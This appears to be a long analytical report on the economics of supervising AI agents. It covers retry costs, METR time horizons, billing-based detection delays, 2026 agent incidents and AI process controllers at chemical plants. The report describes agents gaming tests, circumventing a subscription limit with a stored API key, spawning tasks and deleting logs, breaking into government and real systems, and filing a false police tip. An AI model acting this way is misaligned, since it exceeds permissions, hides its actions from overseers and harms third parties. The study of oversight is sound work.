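In the first version of Stakenborg's model, in *Agent Economics*, a 24-hour task cost 4.3 times as much as a person when an agent did it in one piece, and one to two times as much when it was split into four to eight pieces. The model charges a tenth of a person's hourly rate for each handover, and Stakenborg notes that the next agent may lack information the last one had. Some work, such as strategy or original research, is hard to split.

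A more serious problem for premise 2 is that the check doesn't have to involve a person. Automated tests can check a programming agent's work for a few cents, and Stakenborg suggests that this is why programming agents were the first to succeed commercially. The high cost of failure gives the payer a reason to check the pieces by the cheapest method that works.

### Retrying with nobody watching

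Stakenborg also describes how the incentive can reverse. Suppose the cost of computing falls to 5 cents a step, or $4 per hour of work, and an agent with a ten-hour horizon takes on a ten-hour task. Each attempt costs $40 and half of them succeed, so a success costs $80 on average. Human review would cost $300 for each attempt, or $600 for each success. If an automated test can identify which attempts worked, a customer who wants only the result will let the agent run unwatched and try again when it fails.

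Stakenborg presents this as a danger of very cheap computing, but retrying also costs less than review at the base-case price. Two attempts at $17.60 an hour cost $352, well below the $600 for review. Even a reviewer who prevented the failed attempt would save only $176, and computing would have to cost more than $60 per hour of work before that saving covered the review. The payer therefore already has little financial reason to pay for a human reviewer when a good automated test exists, though without one, someone has to judge the result however cheap the computing is.

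An unwatched run can also do harm that a check of the finished work would miss. Stakenborg estimates that about 5 per cent of ten-hour runs would have unexpected side effects, such as opening network connections or changing files. The reliability formulas give only the chance of failure, so this figure is a guess about what failures look like. At that rate, if review prevented every side effect, the $300 review would pay for itself only if the average side effect cost the payer more than $6,000.

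Some runs may pass the test by exploiting its weaknesses, and repeated attempts create more chances for this to happen. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a survey of evidence on programming agents, cites results from SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming tasks. Attempts at these tasks used an average of 27.2 million tokens, and 13.8 per cent of the attempts showed this kind of cheating.

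Customers may give firms some of the incentive to supervise agents that computing costs don't. By Stakenborg's figures, a firm that sells agents' work without human review makes about $8,500 on each delivered job, compared with $3,300 for a firm that reviews it. But if each client buys ten jobs a month, 98 per cent of clients will find at least one bad result every month. In a simulation where only a tenth of those clients left each month, the firm that reviewed its work was ahead in total profit after about 15 months. Stakenborg stresses that the departure rates are illustrative. The incentive also depends on clients who buy often and can recognise bad work, so it is weak for an annual audit or for agents that a company uses internally. A firm could also keep its clients by using an AI reviewer that caught visible mistakes but missed hidden ones.

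### The early-2026 forecasts and METR's current figures

Stakenborg expected long unsupervised runs to remain uneconomic for some time. The forecasts started from a time horizon of five hours in February 2026. With an assumed doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach 10 hours in September 2026 and 40 hours in November 2027.

Progress has been much faster. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks to its tests. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is a 40-hour horizon, models reached it a year ahead of Stakenborg's schedule.

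The starting point was already out of date. Two weeks after the first version of the model appeared, METR added a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The seven-month doubling time was also an old estimate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's latest figures show no slowdown yet.

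The table applies Stakenborg's formula to both horizons, with κ at 0.7 and the base-case costs unchanged.

| Time horizon | Task length | Success per attempt | Expected attempts | Computing | Review | Total | Person doing the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 8 hours | 38% | 2.6 | $369 | $629 | $998 | $1,200 |
| 5 hours | 40 hours | 5% | 19.5 | $13,744 | $23,427 | $37,172 | $6,000 |
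| 40 hours | 8 hours | 80% | 1.3 | $176 | $300 | $477 | $1,200 |
| 40 hours | 40 hours | 50% | 2 | $1,408 | $2,400 | $3,808 | $6,000 |

The cost of a week-long task has fallen from six times what a person would charge to less than two-thirds of it. Stakenborg expected more capable models to cost more per step. At 50 cents a step, the forecast for a 40-hour horizon, the last total would be $5,600, which is still less than a person would charge.

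The horizon is uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 40 hours could therefore be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. Even 17 hours is longer than the 12 hours that Stakenborg's trend implies for November 2026.

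Longer horizons also lengthen the gaps between checks. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. At four times human speed, an agent would need ten hours for a task that takes a person 40, so it could start in the evening and finish before anyone arrived at work. The run would cost $704 in the base case.

The gains are weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This kind of work still needs a human judge, and because of what judging costs, people will keep doing some of it whatever the price of computing.

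### Pricing the loss instead of the computing

Other work from 2026 puts the loss from failure directly into the decision. Bhati treats an agent's freedom to act as something an organisation pays for out of three budgets: money, risk and human attention. The organisation picks the plan that gives the highest value for:

expected value of usable work − λ × money spent − μ × expected loss from failure − ν × human attention

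The organisation chooses the weights λ, μ and ν, and some security rules apply whatever the result. The formula counts attention as a cost. More expensive computing makes a closely watched plan more attractive only if the watching saves computing, and the nine-minute ceiling limits how much it can save. A larger expected loss from failure can also make close watching more attractive, and that effect has no such limit. Bhati proposes the formula for others to test, and nobody has yet shown that organisations that use it make better decisions.

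Bhati also proposes a "Verification Tax", which divides the cost of testing, review, security checks and rework by the cost of producing the work. In Stakenborg's base case, where review is the only check, the ratio is $30 ÷ $17.60, or 1.7. If the computing cost falls from $17.60 to $4, the ratio rises to 7.5 although the reviewer does the same work. A manager who watched only this ratio might conclude that review had become wasteful. Bhati warns that a low ratio can simply mean people are skipping tests.

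Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, go further and estimate a loss for each run, so that an insurer could price it. They apply the watching inequality to a single decision, so an intervention is justified when the expected loss it avoids is at least its extra cost. Suppose an agent is about to change a customer database, with a 1 per cent chance of causing $50,000 of damage. The expected loss is $500, and a ten-minute check by a person at $100 an hour costs about $17, so the check is worthwhile if it would catch the mistake. In their scoring, a step that only reads a file carries no risk of an insurable loss.

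To estimate the loss, Xu and colleagues sort an agent's actions into types, such as reading, writing or deleting. They score each action for how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, and several other features, then combine the scores with the value of what the customer has at stake. The same action may therefore be harmless in a test system and very expensive in a bank. They tried the method on records of 1,000 real programming runs. One rule flagged runs for review only when the expected saving justified the review, which led it to flag 18.8 per cent of them. It limited the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases to about $3,100. A rule based on a panel of AI reviewers limited the loss to the same amount but flagged 51.3 per cent of runs.

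The dollar amounts came from scenarios based on public incidents, because insurers don't yet have a history of claims for AI agents. Of 300 labels, 295 passed an expert audit, which supports the classification method but not the loss estimates. Xu and colleagues also restrict the method to agents with a defined job and limited permissions, so it doesn't cover agents that set new goals for themselves, which may need supervision most.

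Their rule does not include the price of running the model. An agent on the 43-cent workstation and a frontier agent at $20 an hour deserve the same attention if they can do the same damage. If either had a one-in-a-thousand chance each hour of causing a $100,000 loss that a watcher could prevent, the expected saving would be $100 an hour, enough to pay for a person's full attention. But whoever pays for the watching will count only the losses that fall on them. Xu and colleagues observe that companies that provide agents often disclaim responsibility for the consequences of failure, which leaves their customers with the loss and gives the providers less reason to prevent it.

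### How closely people watch in practice

The best evidence on real supervision comes mostly from programming. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a typical stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, which would cost about 19 cents at $15 an hour. As users gained experience, the share of sessions with automatic approval rose from about 20 to over 40 per cent, and the share of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) that they interrupted rose from 5 to 9 per cent.

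Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that they were mainly concerned with the work. The most common, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which might include some worry about cost. None of the other common reasons involved spending. The shares are approximate because Claude itself classified the interruptions, but they fit the conclusion from the arithmetic that a user waiting for a result has reasons to watch worth much more than 19 cents.

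Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks usually take more steps and so cost more to run. If cost were the main reason people supervised agents, involvement should have risen with complexity. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that the harder tasks may come from experienced users, who delegate more.

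Approving an agent's work doesn't prove that someone read it, either. The programmer Simon Willison writes that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely. Corrections are better evidence that somebody read the work. In a Stanford collection of 6,000 real programming sessions that Bhati cites, users corrected, interrupted or otherwise objected to the agent in 44 per cent of turns. This collection and Anthropic's Claude Code figures largely describe people working alongside an agent, so they are much weaker evidence about agents that run overnight or for weeks.

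In a longer run at University College Dublin, described in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent designed and tested image-recognition models for about ten weeks. It submitted about 150 jobs to a shared cluster, the longest of which ran for about six days, and used around 2,400 chip-hours. At the $4 per chip-hour assumed earlier, those experiments would have cost $9,600, not counting the cost of running the agent. The same amount could pay for 96 hours of a person's attention at $100 an hour. The researchers' complete list of human interventions has nine entries, including the initial instructions and the decision to stop. In between, they mostly changed the agent's tools or instructions, for example when its progress had stalled, and left every choice of experiment to the agent. The list doesn't record how often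 they checked on the agent and decided to do nothing.

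## Finding out who sees the spending, and how soon

Premise 3 of the attention argument is that the payer sees the spending in time to act on it and can tell from it what the system is doing.

### From the usage meter to a person

People normally learn what an agent's work costs in stages. The provider's usage meter records tokens or chip-hours. A dashboard shows the total to anyone who opens it, and an alert goes to named people when the total passes a level they chose. The invoice or card charge comes later and may go to a finance office that knows nothing about the agent. The budget holder, who has the authority to stop the work, may see only a monthly total for a whole department.

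*My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), by a developer posting as dev112, describes a case with most of these stages. The developer was using ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, on a flat-rate subscription to analyse a large collection of images and videos. When one session used up its allowance, the agent wrote programs that sent the work to OpenAI's pay-by-token service, using an access key stored in its working folder. On 19 July those programs made 1,917 requests, which cost about $453. The account had a monthly spending limit of $600, with alerts at 80 and 100 per cent, but the bill for July came to $812.47.

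The developer found the charges on the billing dashboard. The agent's own log did not show them, because it recorded only the requests Codex made itself, not those made by programs Codex had written. This is good evidence for the attention argument, since the spending allowed the developer to discover behaviour that was missing from the log. But the developer found out too late to prevent the charges, and might have found out even later without opening the dashboard.

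Budget holders in large companies can also be slow to find out about overspending. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, writes that Uber reportedly used up its entire 2026 AI programming budget within four months. Amazon reportedly spent $500 million on AI in one month after giving staff access without usage caps. In a survey Lichtenberg cites, 68 per cent of American companies said at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year.

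### Where no bill arrives

Some agents run without producing any charge that a person could notice. On a flat subscription, for example, the subscriber gets no signal unless the agent reaches the usage limit.

On a pooled account, nobody can tell which agent caused which charges. The programs in dev112's case also used a key for Google's models, which the developer's commercial app shared. Google's charges rose sharply at the same time, but the developer couldn't work out how much of the rise the agent had caused. The problem grows with the size of the account. If a company already spends $50,000 a day on AI, the example agent's $360 a day adds 0.7 per cent, which could easily pass for normal variation.

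A company that owns its chips gets no invoice for each agent, and its electricity bill usually covers a whole building. An extra hour on an owned chip costs so little that even a separate electricity meter might show nothing a manager would question.

Studies of ordinary computing suggest that people often pay for machines without checking what the machines are doing. Jonathan Koomey and Jon Taylor examined about 4,000 servers in 2015 and found that 30 per cent had delivered no computing services for at least six months. In a 2025 survey by the software company Flexera, organisations estimated that they wasted 27 per cent of their cloud spending. Managers evidently knew about this waste but had not found all of it.

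Criminals who secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers depend on the same inattention. Google reported in 2021 that intruders were mining on 86 per cent of a sample of 50 recently compromised cloud systems. Because the sample included only known break-ins, it doesn't show how common covert mining is across all cloud systems. None of these figures measures how long an AI agent would go unnoticed. A busy agent may attract attention sooner than an idle server, because it draws more power and somebody may be waiting for its results.

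### How long a sum takes to become noticeable

Where a bill does exist, a simple calculation gives the time before anyone notices it:

time before notice = sum the payer would notice ÷ burn rate

The example agent costs $15 an hour, so someone who would notice an unexpected $1,000 would notice it after 67 hours. Someone who wouldn't notice less than $10,000 would take about 28 days. The table gives the same calculation for other burn rates. The lowest is the electricity for the workstation priced earlier, and the highest is close to that of an accounting agent described below.

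| Burn rate | Time to reach $1,000 | Time to reach $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents an hour | about 7 months | 5.7 years |
| $15 an hour | 67 hours | 28 days |
| $500 an hour | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| $50,000 an hour | 72 seconds | 12 minutes |

Cheaper systems run longer before anyone notices the cost. If an agent's hourly cost halves and the amount the payer would notice stays the same, the agent can run unnoticed for twice as long.

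Only unexpected spending counts towards the noticeable sum. A payer who has approved $360 a day for the example agent will find nothing odd about a $360 bill, whatever the agent did that day. If a fault raises spending from $15 to $20 an hour, only the extra $5 is unexpected, and it takes 200 hours to add up to $1,000.

People also get used to larger bills. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used about $162 worth of tokens a day in July 2026 and more than $600 worth by mid-August. An unauthorised copy of the example agent would have more than tripled that researcher's daily spending in July but raised it by at most 60 per cent in mid-August.

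The formula also assumes that charges appear as soon as the agent incurs them. Wiggers, in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, reports warnings from people who work with cloud systems that billing data runs about a day behind. A day's lag extends the example agent's 67 hours to 91, a fairly small change. For a system that spends $50,000 an hour, the same lag extends 72 seconds to just over 24 hours, by which time it could have spent $1.2 million. Wiggers also describes a three-person agency that was billed $14,000 in a single day after attackers stole its access keys. At that rate, with a one-day lag, attackers would run up $14,000 in charges before any appeared in the billing data.

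### Four bills from 2026

Four incidents from 2026 give some idea of how these delays work in practice, although the published accounts vary a great deal in quality.

DN42 is a hobby network whose members practise running the technology behind the internet. Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, describes how an agent appeared there on 9 May and asked for help to join and index the network. Members began discussing it in their chat channel almost at once, and within two hours one worried that it intended to scan their machines. The agent rented servers on Amazon's cloud service for the job. Its operator shut it down after 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30. Wiggers writes that the money went on oversized cloud infrastructure, so this is the cost of what the agent rented, not of running the model.

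The Codex incident involved a larger sum, but the evidence is weaker. According to Cross, a user asked Codex on 10 July to check the interface of a software product. The agent started 826 further tasks, switched to a more expensive model without asking and moved on to work such as security audits and release preparation. The user had set no spending limits or alerts. Cross estimates the cost at $78,000, but the figure doesn't come from an invoice and is hard to check because the agent deleted most of its own logs.

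Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, described the accounting agent in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) gives the details. A financial services company was using the agent to look for discrepancies in its accounts. When the agent reached a corrupted entry, its tool for formatting records failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the problem. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid requests, which cost about $50,000, or roughly $3.30 each. It also disrupted live transactions, because the company had allowed it to change billing databases as well as read them.

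Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, was using an AI model to write programs over a weekend. Lichtenberg reports that Jenkins's account automatically charged a card another $1,000 whenever the balance ran out. While out at dinner, Jenkins glanced at the usage dashboard and saw that the weekend's work had cost $1,000.

| Incident | Burn rate | Detection delay | What revealed it | What stopped it |
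|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 scan | about $272 an hour | up to 24 hours for the operator | the agent's public requests alerted network members; the operator's source is unknown | the operator shut it down |
| Codex tasks | at least $42 an hour, if the estimate is right | at most 78 days | not reported | not reported |
| Accounting agent | more than $50,000 an hour | under an hour | not reported | not reported |
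| Maxio | about $21 an hour over a 48-hour weekend | at most a weekend | a glance at the dashboard | not reported |

The user disclosed the Codex incident on 26 September, 78 days after the agent started, so someone noticed the spending within 78 days, and the $78,000 total averaged at least $1,000 a day. The true rate was probably far higher, since 826 tasks running in parallel could spend that much within days.

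The DN42 operator's spending would have reached $1,000 in under four hours. If Amazon's billing data was a day behind, the charge would not have appeared until after the operator had shut the agent down. Lan Tian's account also puts the shutdown before the bill. The accounting agent was discovered within the hour, too soon for billing data that was a day behind, so people probably noticed it some faster way, perhaps through the disrupted transactions. Churchill argues that even a prompt alert would have come too late for such a fast run, which is a reason to use a spending cap that stops the work.

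The Maxio case comes closest to the pattern the attention argument predicts, because a person saw a cost and reacted to it. But Jenkins had been directing the work throughout, sometimes from a phone, without noticing what it cost. Jenkins told Lichtenberg that $1,000 was "not that much" but annoying for one weekend. If the agent had cost a tenth as much, the weekend's bill would have been $100, and a chief executive might never have thought about it.

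An agent that nobody is directing can also run up a bill of this size. A writer for Semafor left Codex working on a computer at home while travelling with a poor internet connection. The agent got stuck in a loop, reviewing the same data, and the bill came to just under $500. At $15 an hour, that would be about 33 hours of repetition.

These cases can't show how often bills expose unwanted behaviour, because they became public only after somebody noticed the cost. A $50,000 bill makes news, but an agent that wastes $5 a day on a company account probably won't. The published cases therefore probably make spending look like a better warning than it is.

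### Behaviour that leaves no mark on the bill

In all these incidents, the unwanted behaviour was itself expensive, because the agents rented too many servers, started too many tasks or repeated the same requests. Monitoring spending can reveal faults of this kind, but not an agent that does harm while spending at its normal rate.

A team may know exactly what its AI agents spent and still know little about what they did. Tom's Hardware reports that Peter Steinberger, a developer at OpenAI, published a screenshot showing $1,305,088.81 of spending over 30 days. About 100 Codex agents incurred the charges while working on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, for a team of three people. His employer paid the bill. If the agents ran continuously, each cost about $18 an hour, close to the burn rates worked out earlier. They made 7.6 million requests in those 30 days, so each of the three people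 would have had to check about 84,000 a day to review them all.

A harmful action can cost very little. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, submitted false information about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives. Submitting a web form might take an agent a minute, which would cost 33 cents even at $20 an hour. The payer would have no reason to notice the charge, and would learn nothing about the tip from it.

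Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Of the 81 days between the tip and the notification, at least two months passed before Anthropic discovered the problem and less than three weeks passed afterward. Better monitoring can shorten only the time to detection. The delay after that depends on how quickly a company decides to tell the people affected.

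Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes separate cases in which Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server through a flaw in its software, or got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access code. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world effects. None of these actions would necessarily have cost noticeably more than the models' assigned work.

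Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests that had mistakenly been connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had written and done. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which Anthropic came across in August while preparing material for METR. That set contained the fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Anthropic therefore took at least six months to detect it, even though the company was paying for the computing and had a strong interest in knowing.

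Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. At one minute each, a person would have needed more than 70 years of full-time work to review them. The wider search found no further incidents of similar severity. Searches like this can find behaviour that costs nothing extra, but often only long after it happens.

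The breach of an Australian government website in June has the clearest published timeline, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government body, then turned to a site that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June it broke into that site and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

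Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the breach happened while OpenAI was training a model for internal use, without the safeguards it applies to public products. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after the breach, following a review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The cost of a single run could hardly have stood out among billions, and this run was part of work that OpenAI had already decided to pay for.

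Most of the remaining delay was in reporting. OpenAI waited at least another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, on 10 September. The message went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email. By then, three months had passed since the break-in, and OpenAI had known about it for more than five weeks.

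Services Australia could not have learned of the breach by watching spending, because OpenAI was paying for the agent. The same was true of the Philadelphia police. Even when a bill alerts the payer early, the people at risk may depend on the payer to warn them.

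## Checking an industrial installation

A company that runs a chemical plant or a power station often owns the computers that run its AI, so nobody receives an hourly bill. The computing also costs little compared with the equipment it controls. Both facts weaken the first three premises of the attention argument. People watch many industrial systems closely, but mostly for reasons other than computing costs.

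### Three kinds of system

"AI in the plant" can mean a small controller, a program that uses readings such as temperature and liquid level to calculate how far to open a valve. It is trained in advance, usually on a simulator, and then does only that task on a modest computer near the equipment.

A language-model agent may instead advise the operators, or set targets for conventional controllers to hold. It needs a large server or a connection to a provider, but its output affects the equipment only through a person or a conventional controller. If the company removes that intermediate step, the agent can operate equipment directly, for example by starting pumps through the control system. It then has the running cost of a language model and can do damage in far more ways than a controller with two valves.

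CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes where companies typically use each AI technique. CISA, the American cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, wrote the guidance with eight other government bodies. The guidance divides a plant's computing into levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. None of the examples puts a language model in direct control of equipment. The AI closest to the equipment is therefore usually the cheapest to run, so the attention argument is weakest there.

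### The ENEOS Materials column

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has used a small trained controller at its Yokkaichi plant since 2022. The plant purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber, in a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. The column has to keep its liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible to reduce its need for fresh steam. Weather changes disturb both the liquid level and the use of waste heat.

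Conventional automation could not manage this. The plant had tried PID control, which adjusts a valve based on the gap between a reading and its target, and advanced process control, which predicts the plant's response with a mathematical model. So operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The column still made acceptable product most of the time, apart from occasional brief upsets, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*.

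The controller came from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and learns to score higher. Starting in August 2020, engineers built a simulator of the plant, trained the program on it and checked its decisions against real operating data. Operators then spent six months reviewing the settings it proposed and typing in the ones they accepted. The engineers let it move the valves itself only after this review.

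Yokogawa (2022) reported that the controller ran the column for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. No operator took over, and all the product met its specification. Operators making one round of adjustments every 15 minutes would have made about 3,360 rounds in that time. After a maintenance shutdown, a revised version started in April and ran for nearly a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it. The controller had cut the steam used to maintain the column's liquid level by 40 per cent compared with manual control. In 2026 Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without any problem caused by the model.

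These accounts come from Yokogawa and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the 2026 article, so they might well leave out a near miss. The four years of use are better evidence than the claims of perfect performance, since a plant would be unlikely to keep a controller that long if it gave constant trouble.

The operators now only monitor the column. The controller works within fixed limits, and the plant kept its existing alarms, emergency shutdown functions, and interlocks that block an action unless certain conditions are met. As Sakura described the principle, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The column can run for weeks without anyone touching the valves, but it is still supervised if an operator is following the readings.

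Operators can switch the AI off at any time and go back to the conventional control system. That system never managed the two valves, so someone who still knows how must be available to adjust them by hand again. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment manually. Plant staff described the controller's reliability to Yokogawa as "100%", and people that confident may easily neglect to practise.

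One of the staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* remembers operators phoning several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The column's behaviour caught their attention, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone was thinking about computing costs.

### What the controller costs to run

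Yokogawa's list of the technology used in the 35-day test covers software but gives no figures for the computer that ran the AI. *Refining India 2025* (2025), from the refining industry magazine PTQ, shows only that the trained model is loaded onto a "Control AI Station" at the site.

Yokogawa also sells the same algorithm for a small general-purpose controller, according to its page *What value does AI bring?*. Yokogawa's *OS-free CPU module* lists a two-core, 866-megahertz processor, 1 gigabyte of memory and a current of 1.2 amps. At an assumed 5 volts, the module draws 6 watts and uses about $5 of electricity a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The ENEOS controller may need a larger machine, but even a 500-watt industrial computer would use only about $440 of electricity a year.

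The owner would also lose money by switching the controller off. Suppose the column used $150 of steam an hour under manual control. A 40 per cent reduction saves $60 an hour, or about $526,000 a year, while stopping the controller saves at most a few cents of electricity an hour. Premise 1 fails because running the controller saves the owner more than it costs.

The same incentive exists at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where Yokogawa installed a group of coordinated controllers of this type (Cook, 2025). The plant has since used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, a chemical that removes acid gases, and about 5 per cent less power. As at Yokkaichi, the engineers trained the controllers on a simulator and kept the existing safety functions, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. They introduced the controllers in three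 phases.

### A post staffed at all hours

A language-model agent costs more to run, so the comparison with human labour is closer. Staffing a control-room post at all hours takes 8,760 hours of work a year. After leave, sickness and training, one person can cover about 1,750 of them, so the post needs five people. At $100,000 each, they cost $500,000 a year, or $57 an hour. This is less than the $100 an hour assumed earlier for someone watching an agent.

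| | Cost per hour | Cost per year | Share of the post's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's post | $57 | $500,000 | 100% |
| Agent at $50 an hour | $50 | $438,000 | 88% |
| Agent at $15 an hour | $15 | $131,000 | 26% |
| Local server drawing 10 kilowatts (electricity only, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour) | $1 | $8,760 | 2% |

If the server costs $200,000 and lasts five years, its purchase price adds $40,000 a year, which brings the total to about a tenth of the cost of the post.

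Under the watching inequality, the savings from preventing wasted computing could pay for at most 16 minutes of an operator's time per hour for the $15 agent, 53 minutes for the $50 agent and one minute for the server. But in a plant, the company usually already employs an operator to look after the process. As long as it does, having the operator glance at the AI's decisions costs almost nothing extra.

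Companies have a financial incentive to remove the operator's post. Replacing the operator with the $15-an-hour agent saves $369,000 a year. The $50 agent saves only $62,000, and an agent that costs more than $57 an hour would lose the company money, so a high running cost gives the operator's job some protection. But if the company already has the agent for another purpose, removing the post saves the full $500,000 whatever the agent costs.

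Many industrial agents would cost far less than $15 an hour, because slow processes need only occasional checks. Suppose an agent runs every 15 minutes, reads 20,000 tokens of plant data and writes 1,000 tokens. At the frontier prices assumed earlier, each check costs 12.5 cents, so the agent costs 50 cents an hour, or $4,380 a year.

The plant's own costs are much larger. For example, a plant that uses 20 megawatts of heat and power at an average of $40 per megawatt-hour spends $800 an hour on energy, or about $7 million a year. The $15-an-hour agent would add less than 2 per cent to that bill, and the server about 0.1 per cent, so a manager who looked only at total energy spending would probably miss either. If the plant makes 12 tonnes of product an hour at a margin of $300 a tonne, each hour of lost production costs $3,600, which is enough to run the agent for ten days.

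Lost production is a much better reason to employ an operator. Employing one pays for itself if it prevents 139 hours of lost production a year, or about a dozen 12-hour stoppages. Fewer hours would be enough if the operator also prevented injuries and damage to equipment.

### Local agents that work on engineering models

A company that runs an AI agent on its own machine also has to pay for the agent's failures. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026) measured how much these failures add to the cost. They gave agents tasks such as repairing, tuning and building computer models of power converters, and studying faults on electricity networks. The agents worked unattended but only in simulation, so the results do not show how they would handle live equipment.

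Most of the runs used an open-weight model on a small machine whose graphics processor drew 33 to 38 watts while the model was writing. An independent script checked the results. The model repaired 73 per cent of the faulty converter models, but with a limit of 115,000 output tokens, it built a new one from a specification in only 1 of 48 runs.

If p is the chance of success, the average energy needed for one solved task is:

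energy per solved task = energy of a successful run + ((1 − p) ÷ p) × energy of a failed run

When p is 1/48, each success comes with 47 failures. A successful construction run used about 163 kilojoules and a failed one about 167, so the formula gives 163 + 47 × 167, or roughly 8,000 kilojoules. The measured figure was 8,357 kilojoules (2.3 kilowatt-hours), or about 23 cents of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Time was a bigger problem than electricity, because each success took about 70 hours. Doubling the token limit raised the success rate to 32 in 62 and cut the time to about 5 hours. A cloud model from OpenAI needed 23 minutes.

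A model that uses little energy per attempt can therefore still use a lot per solved task. Another local model, gpt-oss-120b, typically used 8.6 kilojoules on a repair attempt, but it succeeded in only 8 of 111 attempts. It used 215 kilojoules per solved task, compared with about 96 for the main model.

Li and colleagues found that electricity was the smallest cost and labour the largest, because an expert had to write and calibrate independent checks for each new type of task. Most of this labour goes into preparing the checks rather than watching the runs.

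The machine's power draw also reveals very little, because it was about the same while the model was writing, regardless of the task or whether the run succeeded.

In one task, the agent chose control settings for a simulated solar plant. The settings narrowly failed one of the agent's own 22 test cases, but it submitted them anyway, and they failed a test it had not seen. Li and colleagues point out that in a supervised workflow, the engineer who reads the report would check the settings. If the agent could write its settings directly into a real plant, this check would be lost. Measured runs on the network tasks typically used about 80 watt-hours, less than one cent of electricity, so computing costs would give nobody a reason to restore the check.

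### What keeps people in the control room

Before a hazardous plant starts up, its engineers usually go through it part by part and ask what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or a level rose too high. They list the possible causes, the consequences and the safeguards, then estimate how often an accident would still happen.

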